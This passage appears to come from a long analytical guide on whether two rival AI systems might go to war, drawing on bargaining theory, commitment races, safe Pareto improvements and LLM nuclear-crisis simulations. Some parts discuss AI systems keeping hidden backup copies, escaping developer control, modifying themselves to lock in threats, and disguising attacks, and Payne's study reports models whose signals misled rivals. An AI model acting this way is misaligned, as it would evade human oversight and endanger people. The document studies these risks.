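4. War would then be worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.9 = 5.4 to B. If A makes the later offers, it can keep the remaining 3.6, so A gets at most 4.6 in total.

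Waiting is worse for A whoever makes the later offers, so A attacks. B's expected payoff from the war is 3. Both would have preferred a permanent 0.6/0.4 split, which would have been worth 6 to A and 4 to B. But to prevent the attack, B would have to promise A at least 4 of the later benefits, and A knows it couldn't enforce that promise once B was strong enough to get 5.4 by fighting.

In Fearon's version of the model the rising side makes the offers, while in Powell's the declining side does. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when one side's war value is about to rise by more than the bargaining surplus, the amount left after each side gets its current war value. Here B's war value rises by 2.4, from 3 to 5.4, which exceeds the surplus of 10 − 5 − 3 = 2.

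The next table shows how far A's chance has to fall before war becomes attractive.

| A's chance from next year | Most A gets by waiting if B makes the later offers | Most A gets by waiting if A makes them | Does A attack now, for 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5.05 | 6.85 | No |
| 0.45 | 4.15 | 5.95 | Only if B makes the later offers |
| 0.35 | 3.25 | 5.05 | Only if B makes the later offers |
| 0.30 | 2.80 | 4.60 | Yes |

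A's decision also depends on how long the damage from a war would last. If a war destroyed only a tenth of one year's benefits for each side, fighting now would be worth 5.9 to A. A would then attack if its chance of winning were about to fall below roughly 0.53, even if it could make the later offers. With lasting damage, the threshold is about 0.34. Powell considers lasting damage the more natural assumption, but temporary damage might better describe a war involving an AI system that could rebuild quickly.

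Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it is sure the rival would never start a war. Neither side needs to be malicious or to misunderstand the other. A common mistake is therefore to look only for a rival that might attack later. Evidence that B is peaceful doesn't remove A's reason to attack unless it also shows that B wouldn't use its new strength to demand more.

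Fearon believes that preventive motives have been more common in history than fear of an immediate attack. The historian A. J. P. Taylor even claimed that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. In 1914, German leaders feared that Russia was growing stronger and would become more assertive in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. The fear made them more willing to risk a war that other problems then made likely.

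### When the dispute is about power itself

A and B may also draw their strength from the computers they dispute. If B hands some over to avoid a war, A can use them to become more capable and then demand more. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland. Fearon reports that the Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for further concessions, and the two countries went to war.

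Concessions of this kind don't always lead to war. Powell describes Fearon's result that the parties never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in strength. The weaker side gives up a little at a time, and each loss is too small to be worth a war. War becomes a danger when a single concession changes the balance abruptly, as control of a mountain pass might. If war would destroy a fifth of all future benefits, Powell's model implies that the concession would have to raise the recipient's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Handing over a large number of chips in small batches would probably avoid such an abrupt change, but handing over the only factory that makes them might not.

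Goldstein gives the example of a possible conflict between AI and humanity over whether an AI system should have the right to improve itself. Any compromise that allows some self-improvement also allows some shift in power. Two AI systems could have the same dispute over each other's self-improvement.

Powell also shows how a struggle within one side can cause a war with another. Suppose A's developer would let A keep control of its operations with probability 0.5 in peacetime, but 0.9 if A had just won a war. A has a 0.6 chance of winning, war would destroy a fifth of the stock, and A gets nothing if it loses control. War is then worth about 0.43 of the stock to A (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9). A peaceful settlement would have to give A's side at least 0.86 of the stock to match this, but B would concede no more than 0.68. An assessor who treated A and its developer as one party would find a wide bargaining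 range and expect peace.

### Whether one AI system could disable another

A first strike would be most tempting if it could destroy everything the rival needs to fight back. Large data centres make this easier because they can't move and are hard to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellite images and other public information are enough to estimate their capacity. If B ran in only a few data centres, A might be able to disable it with missiles or a cyberattack.

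B could protect itself by keeping copies elsewhere. In an openly speculative essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer A. Nobody imagines an AI system that maps all of its rival's computers and backups, then destroys them so quickly that people mistake the attack for a technical failure. The writer also acknowledges that an attacker might delay if it couldn't confirm that it had found every copy. If B can always keep A unsure of this, A might never attack.

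The surviving copies could deter an attack even if they couldn't win the war. In the example with chances of 0.75 and 0.45, a 0.6/0.4 split becomes stable if each side can lower the other's expected payoff from a surprise attack by just over 0.05. But a surviving backup can't retaliate until it has computers to run on. To deter A, B needs hidden copies with access to computing power, and A has to believe that they exist. As discussed earlier, B may struggle to prove this without exposing their location.

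A single AI system designed to destroy others would not necessarily force all the rest to attack first, although A. Nobody argues that it would. In the earlier example, system A held back when it thought there was an 8% chance that system B was aggressive, because attacking a peaceful B would have been worse than leaving it alone. Attacking B also wouldn't protect A from an aggressive third system, and would probably leave A weaker against it. The argument works only if the risk from the particular rival is high or the gain from surprise is very large.

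### Whether attack would outrun defence

*Offence dominance* is a state of technology in which attacking takes fewer resources or is more effective than defending. It differs from a first-strike advantage. If A and B could each destroy the other's data centres but neither could prevent retaliation, offence would be dominant, yet neither would gain much by striking first. Conversely, a better defence can make a first strike more attractive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile shield. Either would weaken retaliation, even though a shield is defensive. In a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even those of a superintelligence.

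Cyberattacks would probably be the easiest way for AI systems to attack each other. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) finds that publicly known cyber operations have mostly achieved less than strategists expected. The greatest limit has been a shortage of human experts, which AI will reduce. A powerful AI system could run many copies of an expert hacker, so past operations are a poor guide to what A and B could do to each other. But the defender would also have more experts, and could use them to find and fix flaws in its own software.

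To judge whether the attacker or the defender is ahead, an assessor would need to know which flaws remain in the systems that the defender can't do without, and whether the defender could restore those systems before the attacker did anything irreversible. Comparing how many flaws AI systems find in software with how many the software's owners fix would give some idea, but the totals could easily mislead. Suppose A finds 1,000 flaws in software that B uses, and B fixes 990 of them. If one of the other 10 gives A control of B's data centres, B's high rate of repair won't protect it. If all 10 are in programs that B could switch off, B may be safe.

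The balance between attack and defence also differs by type of weapon. AI could help attackers create biological weapons, but these would threaten an AI system mainly by harming the workers who maintain it. Physical attacks on data centres depend on missiles, drones and air defences, which better hacking wouldn't necessarily change much. The balance could be different again in conflicts between star systems. An assessor should therefore estimate the chances of winning for each kind of attack a system could carry out, and be suspicious of any claim that AI favours attack or defence in general.

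### How quickly one system could pull ahead

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AI to gain power quickly relative to humanity. More data and computing power predictably produce more capable systems, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems could increasingly improve themselves. These reasons don't carry over directly to two AI systems, because if A and B both became ten times more capable at the same pace, their chances against each other might hardly change. The risk of preventive war depends on one system pulling ahead, which is more likely if a small lead helps it make the next improvement sooner.

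Slow growth gives the rising side time to compensate the other. Suppose A's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but by 0.05 a year over six years. B can now prevent a war even if it makes all the offers. In the first year, B gives A 0.95 of that year's benefits. Together with what A can expect later, this is worth 5 to A, the same as fighting. B gets the other 5, compared with 3 from war, and similar transfers work in each later year. If the whole fall happened in one year, B couldn't give A enough before B became strong. Negotiating faster wouldn't help, because B would still have too little to give.

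B could instead slow its own growth. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't do this more often, since states have created demilitarised zones and abandoned weapons programmes to prevent wars. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make similar gains. In the running example, B could give A enough computing power to keep A's chance at 0.55, and A would then have no reason to attack. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that controls built into AI hardware could assure states that a rival's AI development won't upset the balance of power. But a system might also pull ahead by finding better algorithms, which are much harder to observe from outside than data centres, so a limit on hardware could give A false confidence.

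### What research on preventive war between states suggests

Several recent studies examine whether one state might attack another to stop it from developing superhuman AI. Because they concern states, they are only an analogy for a conflict between A and B. Analysts disagree about how likely such an attack is. RAND's *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* finds that the probability of war is low, but that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. If the same is true of AI systems, an assessor should pay particular attention to a system that is about to lose its lead.

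*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the danger more seriously. It suggests that leaders might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were clearly improving themselves very fast. But the paper also says that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that sabotage might not work, and that attacking may be too dangerous because the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons.

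These reasons for doubt don't all apply equally to AI systems. A capable AI system is unlikely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Sabotage might still fail, particularly against hidden copies. The threat of nuclear retaliation might deter a system that needs its data centres and power stations, but it would have less effect on one that cared little about human casualties and could survive elsewhere.

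*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It describes two difficulties that B would share. First, a penalty that seems large today may be trivial to a party once it has become much more powerful. In the original example, B would have to promise 4 of the later benefits to A and could gain between 0.4 and 2.2 by breaking the promise, depending on who made the later offers. A deposit larger than that gain would give B reason to keep its promise, but only if the deposit stayed valuable to B as B grew more powerful. Second, a party's intentions can change. A peaceful B might retrain itself or build a successor with different goals.

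Patell and Guest are more optimistic if the rival is uncertain about what will happen. Suppose A isn't sure that B will pull ahead, and thinks its own chance of winning might stay at 0.6 instead of falling to 0.3. If B makes the later offers, A attacks only if it thinks the fall is more than about 19% likely. If A makes them, the fall has to be more than about 85% likely. Modest reassurance could therefore be enough to prevent a war, even if no promise was completely reliable. But under the same uncertainty, news of a breakthrough by B could suddenly push A past its threshold.

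Some proposals would use limited attacks to stop a rival from pulling ahead. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess "mutually assured AI malfunction", an arrangement in which states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. The threat of sabotage might discourage A and B from trying to dominate, but it would also give each a reason to hide its progress and prepare its defences. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making a country's AI infrastructure more resilient. Spare data centres and reliable backups would reduce what A or B could gain from a surprise attack. They would do less to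 prevent a war over a lasting shift in power, because a system that can survive an attack now may still expect to become much weaker than its rival.

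## Check whether the two sides could bind themselves to incompatible demands

If A and B could bind themselves to keep a settlement, fear of a first strike or of a rival's growth need not cause a war. But a system that can bind itself to a promise can probably bind itself to a demand too. A system whose demand clashes with its rival's can ordinarily back down, and will often do better by backing down than by fighting, but if both systems have bound themselves to their demands, neither may be able to. *Incompatible commitments* are binding demands that cannot all be met, so they lead to conflict even if both sides come to regret them. An assessor needs to know what each system could bind itself to demand, and how soon its rival would find out.

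### A demand game

Suppose A and B each bind themselves to demand either 0.4 or 0.6 of the stock, without seeing the other's choice. If the demands add up to 1 or less, each side gets what it demanded. If both demand 0.6, they fight and destroy the whole stock.

| | B asks for 0.4 | B asks for 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A asks for 0.4 | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.4 | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.6 |
| A asks for 0.6 | A gets 0.6, B gets 0.4 | Both get nothing |

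Asking for 0.4 guarantees A 0.4. If q is the chance that B asks for 0.4, asking for 0.6 gives A 0.6q on average, which is more than 0.4 whenever q is above two-thirds. The same is true for B. If each side is 80% sure that the other will ask for 0.4, each expects 0.48 from asking for 0.6. Both then ask for 0.6 and get nothing, although neither miscalculated.

The game has two equilibria in which one side asks for 0.6, the other asks for 0.4 and nothing goes to waste. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each side chooses at random, asking for 0.4 two-thirds of the time and 0.6 otherwise. Both sides then ask for 0.6 one time in nine (1/3 × 1/3). Four times in nine, both ask for 0.4 and leave 0.2 of the stock unclaimed. On average they waste 0.2 of the stock, as much as they would in the running example if war were certain.

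A less destructive war makes clashes more likely. Suppose a clash leads to the usual war, worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. A can ask for 0.55 or 0.65, and B can ask for 0.35 or 0.45. Each side now does better by asking for more if the chance that its rival asks for less is above one-third, and in the mixed equilibrium they fight four times in nine. An assessor who knows only that a war would do little damage therefore has no reason to expect peace.

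The two sides can avoid a clash if one commits visibly before the other chooses. If B learns that A has bound itself to ask for 0.6, B's best reply is to ask for 0.4. But each side gets 0.2 more by going first than by going second, so both want to go first. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying a rival's commitment takes time, both may lock in the demand before either sees the other's commitment.

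The risk of a clash depends on how long verification takes compared with the time between the two sides' commitments. Suppose each side would bind itself to 0.6 at a random moment in a ten-day period, unless it had already verified that the other had done so. If verification takes a day, the chance of a clash is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If it takes an hour, the chance is less than 1%. But if both sides commit within the first hour, a clash is certain even with one-hour verification.

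A could try to avoid this by demanding 0.6 unless B has made the same demand. But DiGiovanni points out that if B can see that A will lower its demand if B's is high, B will make a high demand. A therefore has a reason to leave out the exception.

### Why a system might commit too early

A *commitment race* is a contest to bind oneself to a demand before the other side does, so that the other must yield. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that such races are a danger among agents that care only about the consequences of their options, not how those options arose. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in without retaliating, and gives in to a threat whenever resisting would leave it worse off, even if giving in rewards a bully. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins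 against such an opponent.

A system can get the advantage of committing first even if it commits after its rival. Suppose B binds itself on Monday and A on Tuesday. If B predicted A's demand and lowered its own in response, A got that advantage. Learning about a rival can therefore weaken a system's position, which gives it a reason to commit before thinking much about what the rival will do.

Kokotajlo accepts that an agent would also want to learn more before doing anything drastic, but the advantage of influencing others pushes it to commit sooner, and so with less understanding. In his example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying, and when they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war.

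A small calculation shows how little they might disagree about. Suppose fighting would leave both sides with nothing, A values resources in proportion to its share, and B values them by their square root. Two well-known rules for a fair division give different answers:

- The Nash rule maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives A about 0.667 of the stock.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, which gives A about 0.618 and B about 0.382.

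If A has bound itself to the Nash rule and B to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, A demands 0.667 and B demands 0.382. These demands add up to 1.049, so the two sides destroy the whole stock over a disagreement about less than 5% of it.

Kokotajlo argues that AI systems could commit to threats far more easily than people can, by altering their own code, so costly fights may not be as rare among them as they are among people. He describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she had been able to bind herself to do it. Some AI systems might also be harder to retaliate against, or have less need of a reputation for standing firm. He isn't certain that the problem is large and doesn't consider disastrous commitments the default outcome.

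### Would capable systems refuse to reward an early demand?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that commitment races occur only between agents that act foolishly when they meet a rival who seems committed. A better agent would reject unfair demands just often enough that making them doesn't help the rival. Suppose B considers an even split fair and A demands 0.6 of the total, with both getting nothing if B refuses. If B accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, A gets slightly less than 0.5 on average, so it gains nothing from the demand, no matter how early it committed.

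B has to refuse more often when a war would hurt A less. In the running example, suppose A demands 0.65 but B considers 0.6 A's fair share. A war is worth 0.5 to A, so B has to refuse at least one-third of the time to keep A from gaining by demanding more than 0.6.

This policy also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. In the example with the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, B would accept A's demand of 0.667 about 93% of the time, so the risk of a fight would fall from 100% to about 7%.

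DiGiovanni calls this approach the "Fair Policy" and argues that it solves the problem only if nearly every system capable of high-stakes bargaining uses it, or if rivals choose their demands in response to it. But B refuses to let A's demand determine B's policy, because that would make B exploitable, and A might refuse to take B's policy into account for the same reason. If A has already bound itself to 0.6, B's policy leads to a fight one time in six.

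DiGiovanni doubts that very capable systems would all discover the same best way to bargain, because the best way depends on who else is bargaining. Two systems that have dealt with different rivals or began with different expectations could each be right to adopt a different method. They might also have to make their most important demands before they become very capable.

Another suggestion is to make systems *updateless*, which means they follow the policy that would have looked best before they learned certain facts. Such a system wouldn't need to rush into a crude commitment, since it could later act as a wiser version of its earlier self would have wanted. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless mistakes, such as overlooking a fair rule that both sides would have accepted. But two updateless systems would ignore each other's demands to protect their bargaining power. They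 would face the demand game again, where each asks for 0.6 if it started out confident enough that the other would ask for 0.4.

Yudkowsky has also proposed a way for systems with different ideas of fairness to reach a deal. Each side starts with the division it considers fair, then makes a series of offers that are much worse for itself and slightly worse for the other. Suppose A considers 0.6 for itself fair and B considers 0.5 each fair. A would end up with slightly less than 0.5 and B with slightly less than 0.4. They would waste a little more than the disputed tenth of the stock, but avoid a fight that would destroy all of it. A wouldn't gain by exaggerating, because if it started by claiming 0.65, it would still end up with slightly less than 0.5.

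DiGiovanni considers this procedure promising but doubts that both sides would agree to use it. B might think A would back down without the procedure, and worry that A would demand more if the procedure made a clash less damaging. A could promise not to demand more, but B would have to verify what A would have demanded without the procedure.

Even so, DiGiovanni expects aggressive demands to be unusual, because a wider range of agents will accept fair ones. That seems reasonable for mature systems. Kokotajlo's argument excludes by definition agents that refuse on principle to reward bullies, so the two disagree largely about whether the first powerful AI systems will be such agents. Evidence that a system refuses unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness should lower an assessor's estimate of the risk of war, particularly if its rival does the same.

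### A proposed solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that systems that learn about each other through simulation face little time pressure. Each can wait to simulate the other until it has decided what to demand, so it can think for as long as it likes without weakening its position.

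The post adds a rule to limit the damage if the demands still clash. Suppose each side demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side ends up with 47%, which is only slightly worse than an even split. The extra punishment is meant to stop a side from demanding, say, 70% in the hope that the other will give in, which would otherwise carry no risk.

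Under the same rule, two demands of 60% would leave each side with 20%. If both demanded two-thirds or more, they would destroy everything. The scheme works well only if the two demands are already close to compatible.

Within days, the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw. A could make an exception for any rival that bound itself before it could find out about the exception. The exception would help A whenever it met such a rival, and it couldn't encourage rivals to bind themselves early, because it would only cover those that couldn't have known about it. But if systems reason this way, those that bind themselves in ignorance win, and the race begins again. The author still thinks the rule might stop a small overlap between demands from causing a disaster.

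### How a safe Pareto improvement works

Another approach makes a clash less destructive without changing the demands. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes how the parties play a game so that every party ends up at least as well off as it would have been otherwise, however the original game would have gone.

Suppose A and B each spend 0.05 on weapons before they play the demand game. Both would prefer to disarm together, but a side that disarmed alone would lose everything, so both arm. Every outcome is then 0.05 worse for each side than in the original game. They could instead make a binding agreement to disarm, each write down a demand of "high" or "low", and divide the stock as the agreement specifies.

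| Demands | Result without the agreement | Result with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | A 0.35, B 0.35 | A 0.44, B 0.44 |
| A high, B low | A 0.55, B 0.35 | A 0.56, B 0.44 |
| A low, B high | A 0.35, B 0.55 | A 0.44, B 0.56 |
| Both high | A −0.05, B −0.05 | A 0.20, B 0.20 |

The agreement multiplies each original payoff by 0.6 and adds 0.23. This keeps the strategic situation the same, so a high demand is still the better choice only if the other side is more than two-thirds likely to make a low one. If A and B make the same demands they would have made without the agreement, both are better off in every row.

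No fixed division could achieve this. If each side is sure that the other will give way, each expects 0.55, and the stock is too small to give both that much. Both would still prefer the agreement, because each expects 0.56 from it. They don't have to agree on what is fair or on who would have backed down.

If both demands are high, the agreement makes A and B leave 0.6 of the stock unused, because sharing it would make a high demand risk-free. Both sides would then always write "high" and get 0.5 each, so a side that expected 0.55 without the agreement would refuse to sign. The agreement can reduce the damage from a clash only to the extent that it preserves each side's reasons for caution.

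### What the research has added

The idea began with *surrogate goals*, which Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016. Suppose B designs its successor to care about an empty building that doesn't matter to B's original goal. If the successor is as likely to give in to threats against the building as to threats against its computers, and A finds the building slightly easier to attack, A will threaten the building rather than the computers. If A then carries out the threat, the attack doesn't set back B's original goal. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, generalized this into a theory of how parties could give their representatives different goals without any risk of making a party worse off.

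That theory left open whether parties with definite beliefs about each other would use such improvements. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied parties that act through computer programs able to read each other's code. Each program starts with a default demand. If the demands clash and both programs would accept the same better result, they switch to it.

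In one of their examples, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their users. The first time slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, there is no meeting. Assistants that renegotiate can fall back on the third slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about what the parties believe, each does at least as well by being willing to renegotiate. Each is then guaranteed at least its payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least, where "efficient" means that nobody could gain without someone else losing. In the first demand game, that would be 0.4 each instead of nothing. The guarantee goes no higher because a party that offered its rival more than this minimum might encourage the rival to hold out.

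The guarantee is much weaker if a side can demand any share. Giving the whole stock to A is efficient, so B's least favourite efficient outcome is getting nothing. Renegotiation would still never make B worse off than its default, but it would guarantee B an improvement only if that default were worse than getting nothing. The most destructive threats could be that bad for B, but an ordinary war worth 0.3 to B would not be.

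Reading a rival's code may be impractical, as discussed earlier. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, instead studied commitments that others can check afterwards from the parties' actions. The agreement to write demands on paper is an example of what they call a *token game*, in which the parties choose symbolic moves after binding themselves to act on the result.

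In the paper's example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default, if one country sends its navy and the other only makes a diplomatic claim, the first gets a payoff of 5 and the second gets 0. A token game raises the second country's payoff to 2 and leaves the first's at 5. The countries do this by allowing outcomes that neither would have chosen alone, such as one country claiming the whole seaway.

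Being able to detect cheating doesn't prevent it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or a party's reputation could enforce the commitments, but A and B may have no court above them and no other partners whose trust they need. The side that wrote "low" could still rearm and attack, just as the loser of a lottery could. Token games therefore remove the need to inspect a rival's mind, but the two sides still need a way to enforce the result.

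*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers what parties could achieve if they could also destroy value, pay each other or make contracts with outsiders. Destroying value can make an improvement possible where a plain token game offers none, for the same reason that A and B had to leave part of the stock unused. In two-party games, however, only one party can benefit from such an improvement.

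Payments help in more cases. In one version of Chicken, the first driver gets 6 for holding course if the second swerves, while the second gets 5 for holding course if the first swerves instead. By agreeing on payments, the drivers can use that difference to raise the first driver's payoff in a crash from −9 to −6 while leaving the second driver's payoffs unchanged.

Neither method improves the original demand game, which has no weapons. When one side asks for 0.6 and the other for 0.4, nothing is left over, so neither can gain unless the other loses. Any change that preserved both of those results and the strategic situation would also have to leave the clash as harmful as before.

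An outsider could help even then. Suppose A and B promise that if they both ask for 0.6, they will give the stock to a third system, C, instead of destroying it, and that if they both ask for 0.4, C will get the unclaimed 0.2. In the mixed equilibrium this promise is worth 0.2 on average, so C might pay A and B 0.1 each for it in advance. That would raise their average payoff from 0.4 to 0.5 and eliminate the waste. But C would then profit whenever A and B both asked for 0.6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider can't influence how the parties play, which might not be true of a powerful AI system with a stake in the quarrel.

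They also generated 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine moves per player. With the new methods, especially payments, they found improvements considerably more often than with earlier ones. Random games may not resemble real disputes between AI systems, and payments also tended to make it harder for the parties to agree on which improvement to use.

### Whether each side would have reason to agree

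If both sides adopt a safe Pareto improvement and keep their original demands, neither is worse off. But each side may still lack a reason to adopt it. The main difficulty is that a side might demand more once conflict would harm it less, much as insured people may take more risks.

Suppose B is 90% sure that A will ask for 0.4 in the original demand game. B can expect 0.54 by asking for 0.6. Someone now proposes that if the demands clash, each side should get 0.4 instead of nothing. A would then have nothing to lose by asking for 0.6, and if it did, B would get only 0.4. B would therefore refuse. If A's chance of asking for 0.4 stayed at 90%, B would expect 0.58 and accept, so B needs to be confident that the agreement hasn't changed A's demand.

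DiGiovanni describes two versions of this condition. *Participation independence* means that A makes the same demand whether or not B joins the agreement. *Foreknowledge independence* means that A makes the same demand it would have made had it known beforehand that B wouldn't join. If A asks for 60% whatever B does, but would have asked for 50% had it known that B wouldn't join, it meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers haven't settled which is necessary. The question matters because a developer who expects an agreement to soften any future clash might train a more aggressive system years before the agreement exists.

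A system might also worry about rivals that refuse to take part. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that such rivals won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This is plausible if any rival that bargains harder because the system offers a softer outcome would lose that offer. But a rival might treat any willingness to renegotiate as a sign of weakness, whatever the conditions. A rival might also refuse in order to signal aggressiveness, a reason listed on Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page.

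Even two willing systems have to choose among several improvements. In the game with weapons, disarming saves 0.1 in total. One agreement would give A the whole 0.1 in every row, and another would give it all to B. Both are safe Pareto improvements, so A and B could bind themselves to different ones and clash over how to share the savings. The guarantee proved by DiGiovanni and colleagues solves this problem only up to each side's least favourite efficient outcome, and it assumes that the parties commit at the same time. DiGiovanni reports that unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't need this assumption, though the effects of one side moving first remain unclear.

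The systems could also lose the ability to adopt surrogate goals before they need them. DiGiovanni describes a developer that forbids its AI system to change its values without human approval, as a precaution against misalignment. If a war killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. Surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment, because a system that sets its demands first won't be harmed by the threats it later deflects.

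DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without any outside effort, but that this is far from guaranteed. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that only about two and a half full-time workers are studying the question. An assessor shouldn't assume that A and B will have such an agreement just because both would benefit. Better evidence would be that each system has kept the option open, has made no earlier demand that rules it out, and can show its rival that it wouldn't demand more because of the agreement.

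## Test how well actual AI agents bargain

The calculations so far describe what A and B would do if they reasoned well. Real AI systems might overlook a settlement that both prefer to war, or refuse to concede anything. Clifton's second claim was that AI systems might become able to fight before they can avoid fights. Experiments with today's AI agents provide some evidence about this, but the agents all run on large language models, which may differ greatly from the systems an assessor worries about.

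### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played a copy of itself once. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. Each side then chose a public signal of what it intended and, separately, an action, without seeing the rival's choices for that turn.

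The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Eight were conciliatory, and the mildest of these was a symbolic gesture of restraint. No model chose any of the eight, even when losing badly. The most accommodating action any model took was ordering all forces back to their original positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Otherwise, models de-escalated only by attacking less.

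At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 27% of them.

Signals matched actions about 70% of the time, though only half the time for Gemini. When little was at stake, Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time. In the middle of the range of actions, where nuclear weapons came into play, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. A rival that judged Claude by its early behaviour would therefore have trusted it most just before it began to take more dangerous actions than it announced.

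The results also depended on whether the game had a deadline. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline, and its rivals took advantage of that. It used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline. Gemini lost two of those games after mentioning GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats and predicting that it would hold back again.

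Models reached full nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two cases, both involving GPT-5.2, came from the simulation's random accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear action with one up to three steps more extreme. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a series of tactical strikes in the other.

### How much the rules explain

The rules of the game partly explain the refusal to concede, which looks like the most worrying result. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could propose a ceasefire only by halting its own military activities, and the rules included no binding agreement to divide the territory. Each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted, so a signal couldn't serve as an offer for that turn. If a model cared only about winning,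 as the systems in an earlier example cared only about rank, no outcome was better for both sides than fighting, so refusing to concede wasn't a failure to bargain.

Payne also gave the models roles based loosely on the Cold War and described one of the two leaders as cunning, dramatic and willing to take risks. In the scenario where Gemini chose full nuclear war, Payne told the models that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated would face annihilation. A first-strike advantage that large would rule out every stable division in the calculation given earlier, so theory also predicts an attack there.

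In Payne's defence, models given the same roles behaved very differently. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns, and neither went further than announcing it was considering nuclear weapons. The differences between models therefore seem real, even if the overall level of aggression depended on the set-up.

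The effect of deadlines is harder to judge. GPT-5.2 played twelve games against other models, eight of them with deadlines, and all six of its wins came in those eight. If deadlines had no effect, six wins placed at random would all fall in those eight games only about 3% of the time. But Payne used deadlines only in certain scenarios, including one about a first strike and one about the survival of the government, and those scenarios could have caused some of the difference.

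Escalating at a deadline can also be rational, because a side with little to lose may prefer a gamble to restraint. An assessor should therefore check what A and B would each keep after a defeat.

The tournament had only 21 games, so one or two unusual results could change most of these percentages. Developers have since released newer versions of all three models. The tournament is good evidence that a model's restraint can disappear when its circumstances change, but weaker evidence that AI systems would reject a settlement that was actually available.

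### Single decisions about nuclear weapons

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reported much more restraint. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, answered each prompt five times. In the scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

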